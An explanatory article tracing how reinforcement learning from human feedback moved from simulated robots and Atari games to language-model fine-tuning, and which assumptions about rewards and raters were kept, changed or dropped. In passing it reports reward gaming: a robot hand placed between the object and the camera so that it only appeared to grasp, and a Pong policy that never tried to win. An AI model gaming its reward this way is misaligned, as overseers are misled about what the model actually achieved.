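# Assumptions carried from control-task preference learning into language model fine-tuning

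## Learning from human preferences on simulated robots and games

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on a reward learned from human judgments rather than one written by a programmer. People compare pairs of behaviours and say which is better, a neural network learns to predict their answers, and the system then practises until it scores well with that network. Most people encounter RLHF through chatbots, because AI companies use it to turn raw language models into usable assistants. Its modern form dates to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, which showed on simulated robots and Atari games that a few hours of human comparisons could replace a hand-written reward function.

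Researchers later applied the method to language models with much of its mathematics unchanged, so they also carried over its assumptions about what a reward can depend on and how people choose between two things. Those assumptions were tolerable for teaching a one-legged robot to hop. Some of them fail for open-ended text, though a few fit text better than they fit robots. Telling which are which requires a fairly detailed understanding of the original method.

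### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning a system learns by trial and error. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual formal setting, the Markov decision process. At every step the system observes the current state of its environment and takes an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The rule that picks the action is the policy. Adding up the rewards along a whole run gives the return,

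$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h),$$

where $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

For example, Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, a standard test robot, is the current version of a task that the 2017 experiments used. The robot is a flat, one-legged figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot. Its state is a list of 11 numbers: the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities. Its action is three numbers between −1 and 1, the torques at the three joints. The policy turns the 11 numbers into three torques 125 times per simulated second. At each step the robot receives 1 point for being upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a thousandth of the sum of the squared torques. A robot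 hopping forward at 2 metres per second with all three motors at full power receives 1 + 2 − 0.003 = 2.997 points for that step.

An environment is Markov if its next state depends only on the current state and action. Hopper satisfies this more or less by design, since the positions and velocities of the joints determine what the simulated physics will do next. Assuming a Markovian reward means assuming that the reward also depends only on the current state and action. Hopper's points satisfy this too, because two robots with the same posture, speed and torques earn the same, whatever each was doing a second ago.

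Forward speed is easy to write as a formula, but other goals are harder, even when anyone can recognise them on sight. OpenAI's 2017 announcement of the research, *Learning from human preferences*, describes a two-hour effort to write a reward function by hand that would make Hopper do a backflip. The robot flipped, but much less elegantly than one trained on about 900 human comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to give.

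### Earlier work on preferences

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the approach to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011, one of them led by Riad Akrour. Akrour's group was interested in swarm robotics, where the desired behaviour is defined for the whole swarm and nobody can say what reward an individual robot should get. In the follow-up, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), the learning system demonstrates a complete run and an expert says whether it is better than the best run so far. The algorithm uses these rankings to fit a utility, which is a weighted sum of features such as the share of time the robot spends in each kind of sensor state. A couple of dozen rankings were enough for two small test problems, a car that has to climb a hill and a simulated cancer treatment.

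In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli shortened the runs to snippets, ten steps long in most of their tests, and started both snippets in a pair from the same state. Their "expert" was a program that compared each snippet with what a hidden target policy would have done from that state. It sometimes erred when the two snippets were about equally close.

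Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, made a weaker assumption about preferences, using a partial order in which some pairs of runs have no ranking. Numerical returns put any two runs in a definite order, but people's preferences need not. For example, one course of medical treatment may be better than another on one objective and worse on a second. Earlier researchers had dealt with this by assigning a patient's death a reward of −60, which Fürnkranz and colleagues call largely arbitrary.

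Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) complain in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that most publications do not explicitly state the assumptions on which their algorithms depend. They also note that when two runs begin in different states, the rater may be reacting to a favourable starting state rather than to the behaviour. They knew of no algorithm that could handle this problem.

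### The 2017 algorithm

Christiano and colleagues kept the short snippets but no longer started them from a common state, which they admit makes the answers harder to interpret. They also replaced hand-made features with neural networks. Their method runs in a loop and maintains two networks, the policy and a reward model.

The policy acts in the environment and produces long stretches of behaviour. The system cuts segments from these and shows them to a rater in pairs, as side-by-side video clips of one to two seconds. The rater can answer that one clip is better, that the two are equally good, or that it is impossible to tell. Supervised learning then fits the reward model to these answers, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward model's scores. As the policy's behaviour changes, new segments go to the rater. In practice, these processes run asynchronously.

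The rater judges whole clips, but the policy needs a reward at every step, so something has to connect the two. Christiano and colleagues assume that the rater responds to the partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the segment. Write $\hat r$ for the reward model's score at one step, and $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ for the sums over segments $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$. The predicted probability that the rater prefers the first segment is

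$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp(\hat R_1)}{\exp(\hat R_1) + \exp(\hat R_2)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\hat R_1 - \hat R_2))}, \qquad \hat R_i = \sum_t \hat r(s^i_t, a^i_t).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. Only the difference between the two sums matters, and a logistic curve turns that difference into a probability. Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' Elo scores gives the chance that one beats the other.

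Fitting the reward model means minimising the cross-entropy loss over the database $\mathcal D$ of answers,

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{i \in \mathcal D} \Big[ y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \Big],$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first clip of pair $i$, and $y_i$ records the actual answer: 1 for the first clip, 0 for the second and ½ for a tie. When the rater cannot tell, the pair does not enter the database at all.

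Suppose the reward model's scores sum to 3 over one clip and to 1 over the other. The difference is 2, so the predicted chance that the rater prefers the first clip is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. If the rater prefers the first clip, the loss for this pair is about 0.13. If the rater prefers the other clip, the loss is about 2.13, and training will push the two sums closer together or reverse their order.

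People sometimes press the wrong key or look away, even when one clip is obviously better. When the difference in reward is very large, the plain formula gives such a mistake almost no probability, so a single one can produce an enormous loss and change the reward model a lot. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, with either clip equally likely to be chosen. The 0.88 becomes 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.84. No prediction can rise above 0.95, which caps the loss from one wrong answer at about 3.

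The comparisons also don't determine the zero point of the reward. Adding 5 to the score of every step raises both partial returns by the same amount if the clips are equally long, so no prediction changes. Christiano and colleagues therefore shift the scores to an average of zero. They had also removed all episodes of variable length, because an episode that ends when the robot falls over reveals that falling is bad. The policy therefore could not control episode length, so a constant bonus per step favoured no policy over another and the choice of zero point was harmless on their tasks.

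"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trained its policies with two standard algorithms, trust region policy optimization for the robots and advantage actor-critic for Atari. Both tolerate a reward function that keeps changing during training. The policy was trained on rewards well beyond the length of a single clip. On Atari, a clip was 25 steps long and the discount factor was 0.99, so a reward 100 steps in the future, four clip lengths away, still counted for more than a third of its full value. Raters never judged behavior over that many steps, so the method relies on the step scores learned from clips carrying over to longer runs.

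Human time was scarce, so Christiano and colleagues chose the length of the clips and the pairs to compare with the aim of saving it. Raters needed a while just to understand what was happening in a very short clip, but beyond a certain length the time per answer grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The team looked for the shortest length at which this proportionality began. To choose pairs, they trained three reward models on different samples of the data, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and sent the rater those on which the models disagreed most. They call this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

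### What the experiments found

A learned reward is easier to evaluate when there is a true reward to compare it with. Christiano and colleagues therefore used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had reward functions. They hid these rewards from the learner (on Atari they blacked out the on-screen score) and used them to measure the result. Each task had three versions. In the first, human contractors answered the queries after reading a one- or two-sentence description. In the second, the queries went to a synthetic rater, a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. In the third, the policy trained directly on the true reward, as in normal reinforcement learning.

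Contractors took three to five seconds per answer, so a whole experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that raters gave feedback on about 0.1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. For Atari, the labour cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost $25.

On the robots, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, depending on the task. With 1,400 synthetic answers, the policies did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward is also high for behaviour that usually leads to something good, and so provides more guidance along the way. On one task, a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers worked better than synthetic ones. The instructions had asked people to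 prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

The Atari games were harder than the robot tasks. Contractors answered 5,500 queries per game, and their answers typically led to slightly worse results than the same number of synthetic answers, often about as good as with 40% fewer. The learned reward came close to the true one on BeamRider and Pong with only 3,300 synthetic answers, but never matched it on Breakout and Space Invaders. In the driving game Enduro, training on human answers worked better than training on the game's own score, because the raters rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and a beginner almost never passes one by accident. This helps learning, but it also means that the raters were not adding up the game's points, which the formula assumes they would do if the points were the reward.

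Qbert, in which the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, was the clear failure. With human raters, the policy never learned to clear the first level. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's own account of the work, that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout. With synthetic answers, the policy eventually performed nearly as well as it did with the true reward, so the reward could be learned from clips and the problem was with the human answers. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch.

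*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) partly supports their explanation. It used the same preference formula and plotted the learned reward against the true one. In Qbert, the reward model trained on human answers did not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two over 25 steps, but it tracked the game score well over 1,000 steps. However, the 2018 policies also started from human demonstrations, and Qbert was among the games that gained most from those, so the missing detail may be only part of why the 2017 version got stuck.

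These results are weaker evidence about the assumptions than the number of experiments suggests. The synthetic rater prefers whichever clip has the higher sum of true rewards, so it satisfies most of the assumptions by construction. It applies a single, unchanging score, adds it up over the steps of a clip, and has complete information. Success with such a rater shows that the method works when the assumptions hold. Only the human runs test whether they do hold, and there was one human run per task, compared with averages of five synthetic runs on the robots and three on Atari. On two of the robot tasks, the human was one of the researchers. The researchers also gave the feedback for behaviours that had no existing reward function, such as the backflip, a robot running on one leg, and a car in Enduro that keeps level with the traffic, and they judged the results by eye.

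The contractors' instructions also nudged them towards judging clips as the model assumed. Raters were to pick the clip "in which better things happen", consider only events they saw, and, on Atari, ignore how the player had got into its situation. For Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a target, the instructions said that being close for half the clip and far away for the other half is worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. A penalty that grows with the square of the distance, summed over the clip, gives the same ranking. Without that instruction, a rater might well have preferred the arm that got close to the target.

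### The assumptions

Christiano and colleagues flagged some of the following assumptions themselves and left others to the set-up.

1. Every step has a reward of its own, which depends only on what the system observes and does at that step. The researchers flagged this one. On Atari their reward model looks at the last four frames, and they note that in general a reward might depend on the entire history, in which case a network with memory could model it.

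2. Raters judge a clip by the sum of its step rewards, and the two clips are equally long. The formula has no discounting, and a footnote in the 2017 paper concedes that this treats the rater as indifferent to when in the clip something happens. The researchers thought that a discount would have been just as reasonable. They did not consider that raters might look at something other than a sum, for instance at regret, meaning how far the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour from the same starting point.

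3. A single latent score lies behind all the answers. Wirth and colleagues note that such a score always exists provided that no two runs are incomparable, which is the very condition that Fürnkranz and colleagues declined to impose. Since the 2017 method discards every "can't tell", a rater who finds two clips truly incomparable leaves no trace in the reward model.

4. Errors are random. Some come from the logistic curve, which makes close calls uncertain, and the rest from the 10% of coin flips, which the researchers introduced openly as a correction. Neither allows for a mistake that most raters make in the same direction.

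5. Everything that matters is visible in the clip. The original robot tasks penalise large torques, and Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque. OpenAI reported what can happen otherwise: a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The fix was to draw thick lines into the scene that made depth easier to judge.

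6. The rater is fixed, so that one reward function can explain all the answers, whoever gives them and whenever. The researchers named inconsistency between contractors who labelled the same run as a possible reason for the weaker human results on Atari. They did not discuss raters whose standards shift as the policy improves. Other researchers had already built a method on that idea, called COACH, which Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, describe as treating feedback as a judgment relative to the current policy, so that praise fades once good behaviour becomes normal.

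7. Fresh comparisons keep arriving during training, so that the reward model has seen the kind of behaviour it must score. Christiano and colleagues tested this directly, and with queries gathered only at the start one Pong policy learned to rally forever without trying to win a point.

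## How the method was moved from control tasks to text

Two years after the Atari experiments, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tried the method on a language model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). A language model is a network that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes by drawing one token after another. The researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on four tasks: continuing a book passage cheerfully, continuing one with vivid physical description, summarising news articles, and summarising Reddit posts. Three of the eight authors had also worked on the 2017 paper. The team describes its approach as "straightforwardly applying reward learning to language generation", but it changed several things, and most of the changes affect an assumption.

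### The 2019 set-up

In the control experiments, a rater compared two clips that might begin in quite different situations. In the 2019 experiments, the rater read several responses to the same prompt. This removed the problem of favourable starting states, for which Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had also avoided the problem, but they needed a simulator that could return to any chosen state. With a language model, researchers only have to send the same prompt again.

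Raters picked the best of four responses, because reading the prompt takes time and four options make better use of that time than two. The reward model $r$ gives a score to each response $y_i$ to the prompt $x$, and training minimises

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}\right],$$

where $y_b$ is the response that the rater picked. If the four scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the predicted chance that the rater picks the first is about 0.53. With only two options, the fraction becomes the Bradley–Terry formula of 2017.

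Ziegler and colleagues left out some of the 2017 safeguards. Their loss makes no allowance for random answers, whereas Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% were random. Raters had to choose one of the four options and could not answer "equally good" or "can't tell". Ziegler and colleagues also sampled their queries at random instead of looking for ones on which several reward models disagreed.

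The biggest change is that the reward model scores the prompt and whole response together, with a single number, instead of scoring each step. That number can depend on anything in the text, including things a sum of separate step rewards could not capture, such as whether the last sentence contradicts the first. Responses also no longer need to be the same length, though the researchers kept their lengths similar by cutting each continuation at a full stop between the 16th and 24th token. During training, they gave a fixed score of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in that range.

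The policy and the reward model both start from the pretrained language model, but the reward model has a new final layer that outputs a single number. For the two style tasks, 5,000 answers from raters were enough to train the reward model. Raters then preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Summarization went less well because the policies mostly learned to copy whole sentences, and the raters liked this copying more than the researchers did.

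### The KL penalty

A policy that starts from a pretrained model can already write, and training can destroy that ability. When Ziegler and colleagues maximised a sentiment score with nothing to hold the policy back, it produced strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". They therefore trained on a modified reward,

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)},$$

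where $\rho$ is the original language model, $\pi$ is the policy being trained and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has become 20 times as likely as the original model to write a certain response. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so that response loses 0.3 points.

The average of this log ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For the cheerful continuations, the researchers adjusted $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near 10. At that value, a typical continuation became about 22,000 times as likely as before, or a factor of about 1.5 for each of its 24 tokens.

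Ziegler and colleagues give the penalty three jobs:

1. It acts as an entropy bonus, meaning a reward for keeping the output varied.
2. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid.
3. In the style tasks, it is part of the definition of the task. Raters judged only the style, and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The KL penalty keeps the model's outputs varied, but that alone does not explain why it works, because replacing it with a plain entropy bonus still produced gibberish. The penalty also keeps outputs within the range where the reward model is reliable. In 2017, fresh human comparisons largely served this purpose. Trust region policy optimization, the algorithm that trained the 2017 robots, also limits a KL divergence, but only between successive updates, so the policy can still drift arbitrarily far from its starting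 point over many updates.

The third job is the main departure from the control work, because part of the goal now comes from the pretrained model and not from raters' choices. A bug showed how separate the two parts are. It flipped the sign of the reward but left intact the penalty that keeps the output close to natural language. The instructions had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so while the researchers slept, the policy learned to write only that, whatever the prompt. The penalty kept the text fluent but did not correct the wrong reward.

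The penalised objective also has a known best solution,

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x) \propto \rho(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Ideal training changes the probabilities of responses that the original model could already give. With $\beta$ at 0.1, if two responses were equally likely at first and one scores 0.3 higher, the higher-scoring response ends up about 20 times as likely as the other.

### Summaries and instructions

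Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, kept most of this design and concentrated on summaries of Reddit posts. They went back to having raters compare pairs, and collected almost 65,000 comparisons. They sent the pairs out in large batches and retrained the models between batches, because quality had been hard to control when answers arrived continuously. Their policy started from a model they had fine-tuned on human-written summaries.

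The policy still picks one token at a time, but it receives a reward only when the summary is complete, and that reward is not discounted. The discount factor of 0.99 used in the Atari experiments would reduce the reward for a 48-token summary to about 62% of its value at the first token, and would penalize longer summaries just for their length.

Stiennon and colleagues give the KL penalty two purposes: encouraging variety and keeping the output close to familiar text. They drop the third purpose, keeping the text coherent, presumably because raters now judged each summary as a whole, including whether it made sense. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned from examples.

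However, the trained models wrote longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered the preference for the largest model's summaries by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%. The 2017 experiments could not have had this problem, because both clips in a pair were equally long.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then applied the method to almost anything that people typed into OpenAI's system, from brainstorming to questions and stories. The resulting models were called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into all of its possible pairs, which gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. Ranking saves a lot of reading, but it cannot record circular preferences within one rater's answers to one prompt, such as preferring A to B, B to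 C and C to A. Such preferences would be evidence against a single underlying score.

Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a "bandit environment". The language model receives a prompt, writes a response, gets a reward, and the episode ends. This is a contextual bandit, a much simpler problem than controlling a robot, because the model's response doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

The researchers kept the KL penalty and added a second way to keep the model close to the original. Fine-tuning had made the model worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation, so they mixed in ordinary next-token training on the kind of text that GPT-3 had learned from. This greatly reduced the declines. They could have repeated the whole cycle with new comparisons each time, but most of their comparisons came from models that had only had supervised training.

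Raters preferred the responses of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. Both models are long obsolete, but InstructGPT's training method remained in use. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT in the same way, apart from slight differences in data collection. The textbook treats InstructGPT's three steps (training on examples, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning) as the canonical form of RLHF, to which later developers have added many more stages.

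### DPO: no separate reward model

InstructGPT's recipe requires training several networks and generating text throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut called DPO. It begins with the best solution to the penalised objective, written out in full:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x) = \frac{\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $\rho$ is again the starting model, and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities of all responses to $x$ add up to 1. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

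$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. What remains of each reward is $g(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$, which contains only the language model being trained, $\pi$, and its starting point. The loss is then

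$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(g(y^{+}) - g(y^{-})\big)\big],$$

where $y^{+}$ is the response that the rater preferred, $y^{-}$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1, and that training has made the preferred response 20 times as likely as it was and left the other unchanged. The difference is then 0.3, the predicted chance that the rater prefers the first response is about 0.57, and the loss is about 0.55.

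The $Z$ terms cancel because both texts in a comparison continue the same prompt, a change that Ziegler and colleagues made in 2019. With clips that begin in different states, as in 2017, the two terms would differ and stay in the formula. DPO also relies on the fact that comparisons do not fix the reward's zero point. With text, the zero point can differ for every prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues show that this changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

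DPO removes the separate reward model but keeps most of the assumptions behind it. Each response still has one latent score, and a logistic function still converts score differences into choice probabilities. The derivation treats the fixed set of comparisons as samples from a single, unchanging distribution of preferences. The KL penalty also remains, inside the loss. InstructGPT had kept the step in which the model writes new responses during training and the reward model scores them. DPO drops this step, so the model gets no score for behavior it develops during training.

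In the 2023 experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions. Many developers of open models adopted it over the next year. Lambert, who helped train some of those models, now judges that reinforcement learning still gives better results despite being harder to set up, though he admits its advantage is hard to quantify.

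### What was kept, changed and dropped

The first seven rows below follow the list of assumptions in the 2017 method. The last two describe differences in set-up that matter just as much for text.

| Assumption | 2017 form | Form in language model fine-tuning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns reward | Each step, judged on what the system observes and does at that step | The prompt and the whole response together | Changed |
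| How raters judge | By the sum of step rewards over two equally long clips | By one score per response; lengths were roughly matched in 2019 and now vary | Dropped |
| Single latent score | One score explains all answers | The same, including in DPO | Kept |
| Random errors | A logistic curve, plus 10% coin flips | The logistic curve alone | Kept, without the safeguard |
| Visible evidence | Everything that matters shows in the clip | Everything that matters shows in the text | Kept |
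| Fixed rater | One reward function for all raters at all times | One reward model or one DPO loss for all raters at all times | Kept |
| Fresh comparisons | They arrive throughout training | Batches in 2020, mostly early models' responses in InstructGPT, a fixed set in DPO | Dropped in stages |
| Common starting point | Clips may begin in different states | Responses answer the same prompt | Changed |
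| Value of the starting model | No counterpart | The original model is good enough to be worth staying close to | Added |

An assumption that was kept may be less safe in its new setting. One example is the assumption that the evidence is visible to the person judging. Anyone watching Hopper can see whether it has fallen over. But InstructGPT's contractors judged responses to other people's prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor might misread what the user wanted.

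### Assumptions and presumptions

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace RLHF back to a 1662 logic textbook, Bentham's utilitarianism and 1950s control theory. They argue that control engineers work on problems where success is clearly defined, such as using the least energy, while RLHF applies the same optimization methods to human values, which are much vaguer. They consider this shift the primary risk of learning human preferences for language models.

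They distinguish *assumptions*, which a theoretical literature states openly, from *presumptions*, which practitioners adopt without stating them. The four assumptions are that human preferences and goals exist, that all of them can be measured, that a higher reward means better behaviour, and that reward maximization problems have optimal solutions. The six presumptions are closer to daily practice:

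1. Finite data is enough to reach optimal solutions in complex environments.
2. Reward functions remain a good target even though people's preferences shift with time and context.
3. Pairwise preferences are a suitable basis for human values.
4. One model can represent many people by aggregating their preferences.
5. The only preferences in the model are those in the data collected for it.
6. Training extracts users' preferences uniformly.

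This is a conceptual history without experiments, so readers can use it to decide where to look for failures but not to judge how serious they are. There is little doubt that an optimal solution exists for text, since the formula that DPO starts from gives one for any reward model. The weak point is the preceding assumption, that a higher score means a better response.

The fifth presumption arose largely from the move to text. A reward model for text begins as a language model trained on much of the internet, and Lambert and colleagues point out that it may carry social biases that no rater expressed. However, none of the ten entries concerns whether raters can see what matters, or whether the comparisons cover what the policy will later do.

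Lambert's 2026 book repeats much of this history and adds a more technical comparison of standard reinforcement learning and RLHF. In RLHF, a learned model supplies the reward, the response does not determine the next prompt, and the reward covers the whole response without discounting. The 2017 experiments already used a learned reward, so only the other two differences came with the move to text. Those two make the problem easier, as long as each conversation is one prompt and one reply. Longer conversations bring back some of the structure of a control task, and Lambert notes that they can be modelled as one.

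### How much still depends on human comparisons

Human comparisons were central to fine-tuning language models in 2022, but by 2026 they were used in one stage among several. Lambert divides post-training, which is everything that happens after a model's initial training on large amounts of text, into three stages. Developers fine-tune the model on example responses, then on preferences, and then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

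Tülu 3, an open recipe from late 2024 that Lambert helped to create, used about a million examples, about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, relied more on checkable problems. It used reward models trained on preferences only in the last of its four training stages, alongside more checkable problems.

In 2026 recipes, developers often train separate specialist models, for example in maths or coding, with large amounts of reinforcement learning. They then merge them by training one final model to match the specialists' token probabilities on text the final model writes itself. No rater takes part in the merging, though the specialists can pass on what they learned from earlier preference training.

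It is less clear how many of the remaining comparisons come from people. Lambert puts the price of one human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. He puts the price of an answer from an AI model at less than a cent. In academic experiments, AI preferences work about as well as human ones. Yet the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage, and some developers, such as NVIDIA, report using a mixture of the two.

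Lambert has bought such data himself, so he is well placed to judge, but he also writes that the exact balance in the latest models is unknown. The evidence supports the claim that human comparisons are no longer central, but it is not enough to put a figure on their share or to conclude that they have become unnecessary.

The alternatives avoid different assumptions, and AI raters avoid the fewest. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model uses a written principle to pick the better of two responses. RLHF then proceeds as usual, with the same single score, logistic curve and KL penalty. An AI rater does not get tired, and its standards will not change halfway through a dataset unless its developers change it, so it may be closer than any person to the fixed rater assumed in 2017.

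Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. For example, language models tend to prefer their own responses. If he is right, the assumption that errors are random fits AI raters worse than it fits people, because collecting more answers averages out noise but not a shared bias.

Rubrics are further removed from comparisons. For each prompt, a developer or a language model writes a list of criteria, and another model checks a response against them. One of Lambert's examples is a request for five mysterious artifacts for a museum exhibition. Its rubric has ten criteria, including a hard rule requiring exactly five artifacts and a softer principle that the language should stimulate curiosity.

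Nobody has to choose between two responses, so the Bradley–Terry model is unnecessary. The rubric also makes explicit what counts towards the reward, unlike a learned score. But reinforcement learning still needs a single number, so someone has to decide how to weigh curiosity against a missing artifact. The judge can also reward only what it can recognise in the text.

Checkable rewards avoid the most assumptions. They involve no rater, so there is no latent preference to infer and no standard that could drift, and a program can score whatever the policy writes, however far the policy has moved from its starting point. In a sense this is a return to the hand-written reward functions that Christiano and colleagues wanted to replace, and it has the same limit. A program can check a proof or run code, but nobody has written one that recognises a good poem about a goldfish, which is Lambert's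 example of why preferences are needed.

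## Rewards that depend only on the current step

The 2017 preference formula relies on two assumptions that are easy to confuse. The first is that rewards are Markovian, meaning that nothing earlier affects the reward for a step. The second is that a behaviour's value is the sum of its step rewards, all weighted equally.

The claim that rewards depend only on the current step and the claim that they add up can each fail while the other holds. If a treasure chest gives points only to a player who has already found the key, the reward for opening it depends on the past, but the player's total is still the sum of the rewards. If a rater judges a clip by its single worst moment, each moment can have its own score, but the sum of those scores doesn't match the rater's judgment. For robots, both claims rule out some possible preferences, and there is evidence against both. For text, the first claim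 rules out almost nothing, and most of the problems come from a condition attached to the second, that the two behaviours being compared are equally long.

### Evidence from control tasks

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, tested the first claim and left the second in place. They wrote the worth of a run $\xi$ as

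$$G(\xi) = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t),$$

where $h$ is a hidden state, a running memory that the function $\delta$ updates at every step. The rewards still add up with equal weight, but each can now depend on the past.

They built five tasks that need such a memory. In four of them, an agent moves around a flat room towards a treasure zone, and the state contains only its position. In the Key task, the treasure gives no reward unless the agent has first visited another zone. In the Timer task, the agent loses a point for each step it spends in the treasure zone during the first 50 steps and gains a point for each step there after that. In the fifth task, a lunar lander has to spend 50 steps on its pad, then take off again and hover.

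On the Key task, a reward model without memory predicted the total reward of a run with a mean squared error of 7.764, compared with 0.391 for the memory model that did best across the tasks. The policy needed the memory too, since agents that saw only their position did badly even when trained on the true reward. The memory model was also fairly robust to label errors. On nearly every measure, the researchers had to swap at least 30% of its training labels before it did as badly as the memoryless model with perfect labels.

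However, a program calculated the labels as totals, without human comparisons, and the researchers designed the tasks so that a memoryless model would fail. The results show how much a false Markov assumption hurts performance, but they provide little evidence of how often people's preferences violate it.

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) used human answers and relaxed both claims. Its model replaces the plain sum $\sum_t \hat r_t$ with a weighted one, $\sum_t w_t \hat r_t$. The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip. A weight that depended only on the current step would be redundant, because the reward could include it. The design was motivated partly by psychological research showing that people's judgments of an experience depend heavily on its most striking moments.

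They compared three reward models on the same human answers, with 100 to 1,000 comparisons per task, and trained policies on recorded behaviour. Each row of the table is an average over four tasks, with eight runs per task. The robot arm scores are success rates in percent, and in the other rows 100 means expert performance.

| Tasks | Current step, equal weights | History, equal weights | History, learned weights | True reward |
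|---|---|---|---|---|
| A four-legged robot in a maze | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 | 58.79 |
| Hopping and walking robots | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 | 84.37 |
| A robot arm | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 | 78.56 |

In the mazes, adding history alone raised the average score by only four points. Almost all of that gain came from one of the four mazes, and results got worse in both large ones. Adding learned weights raised the average by another 25 points. This suggests that equal weighting was the more harmful of the two assumptions, but the type of network may explain some of the difference, because the equal-weight model with history used an older type (an LSTM) and the weighted one used a transformer.

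Kim and colleagues use the weights only to fit the human answers, then train the policy on the unweighted $\hat r_t$. Any benefit from the weights therefore comes from helping the network learn better step rewards. In the maze clips, the weights peaked when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped onto its back.

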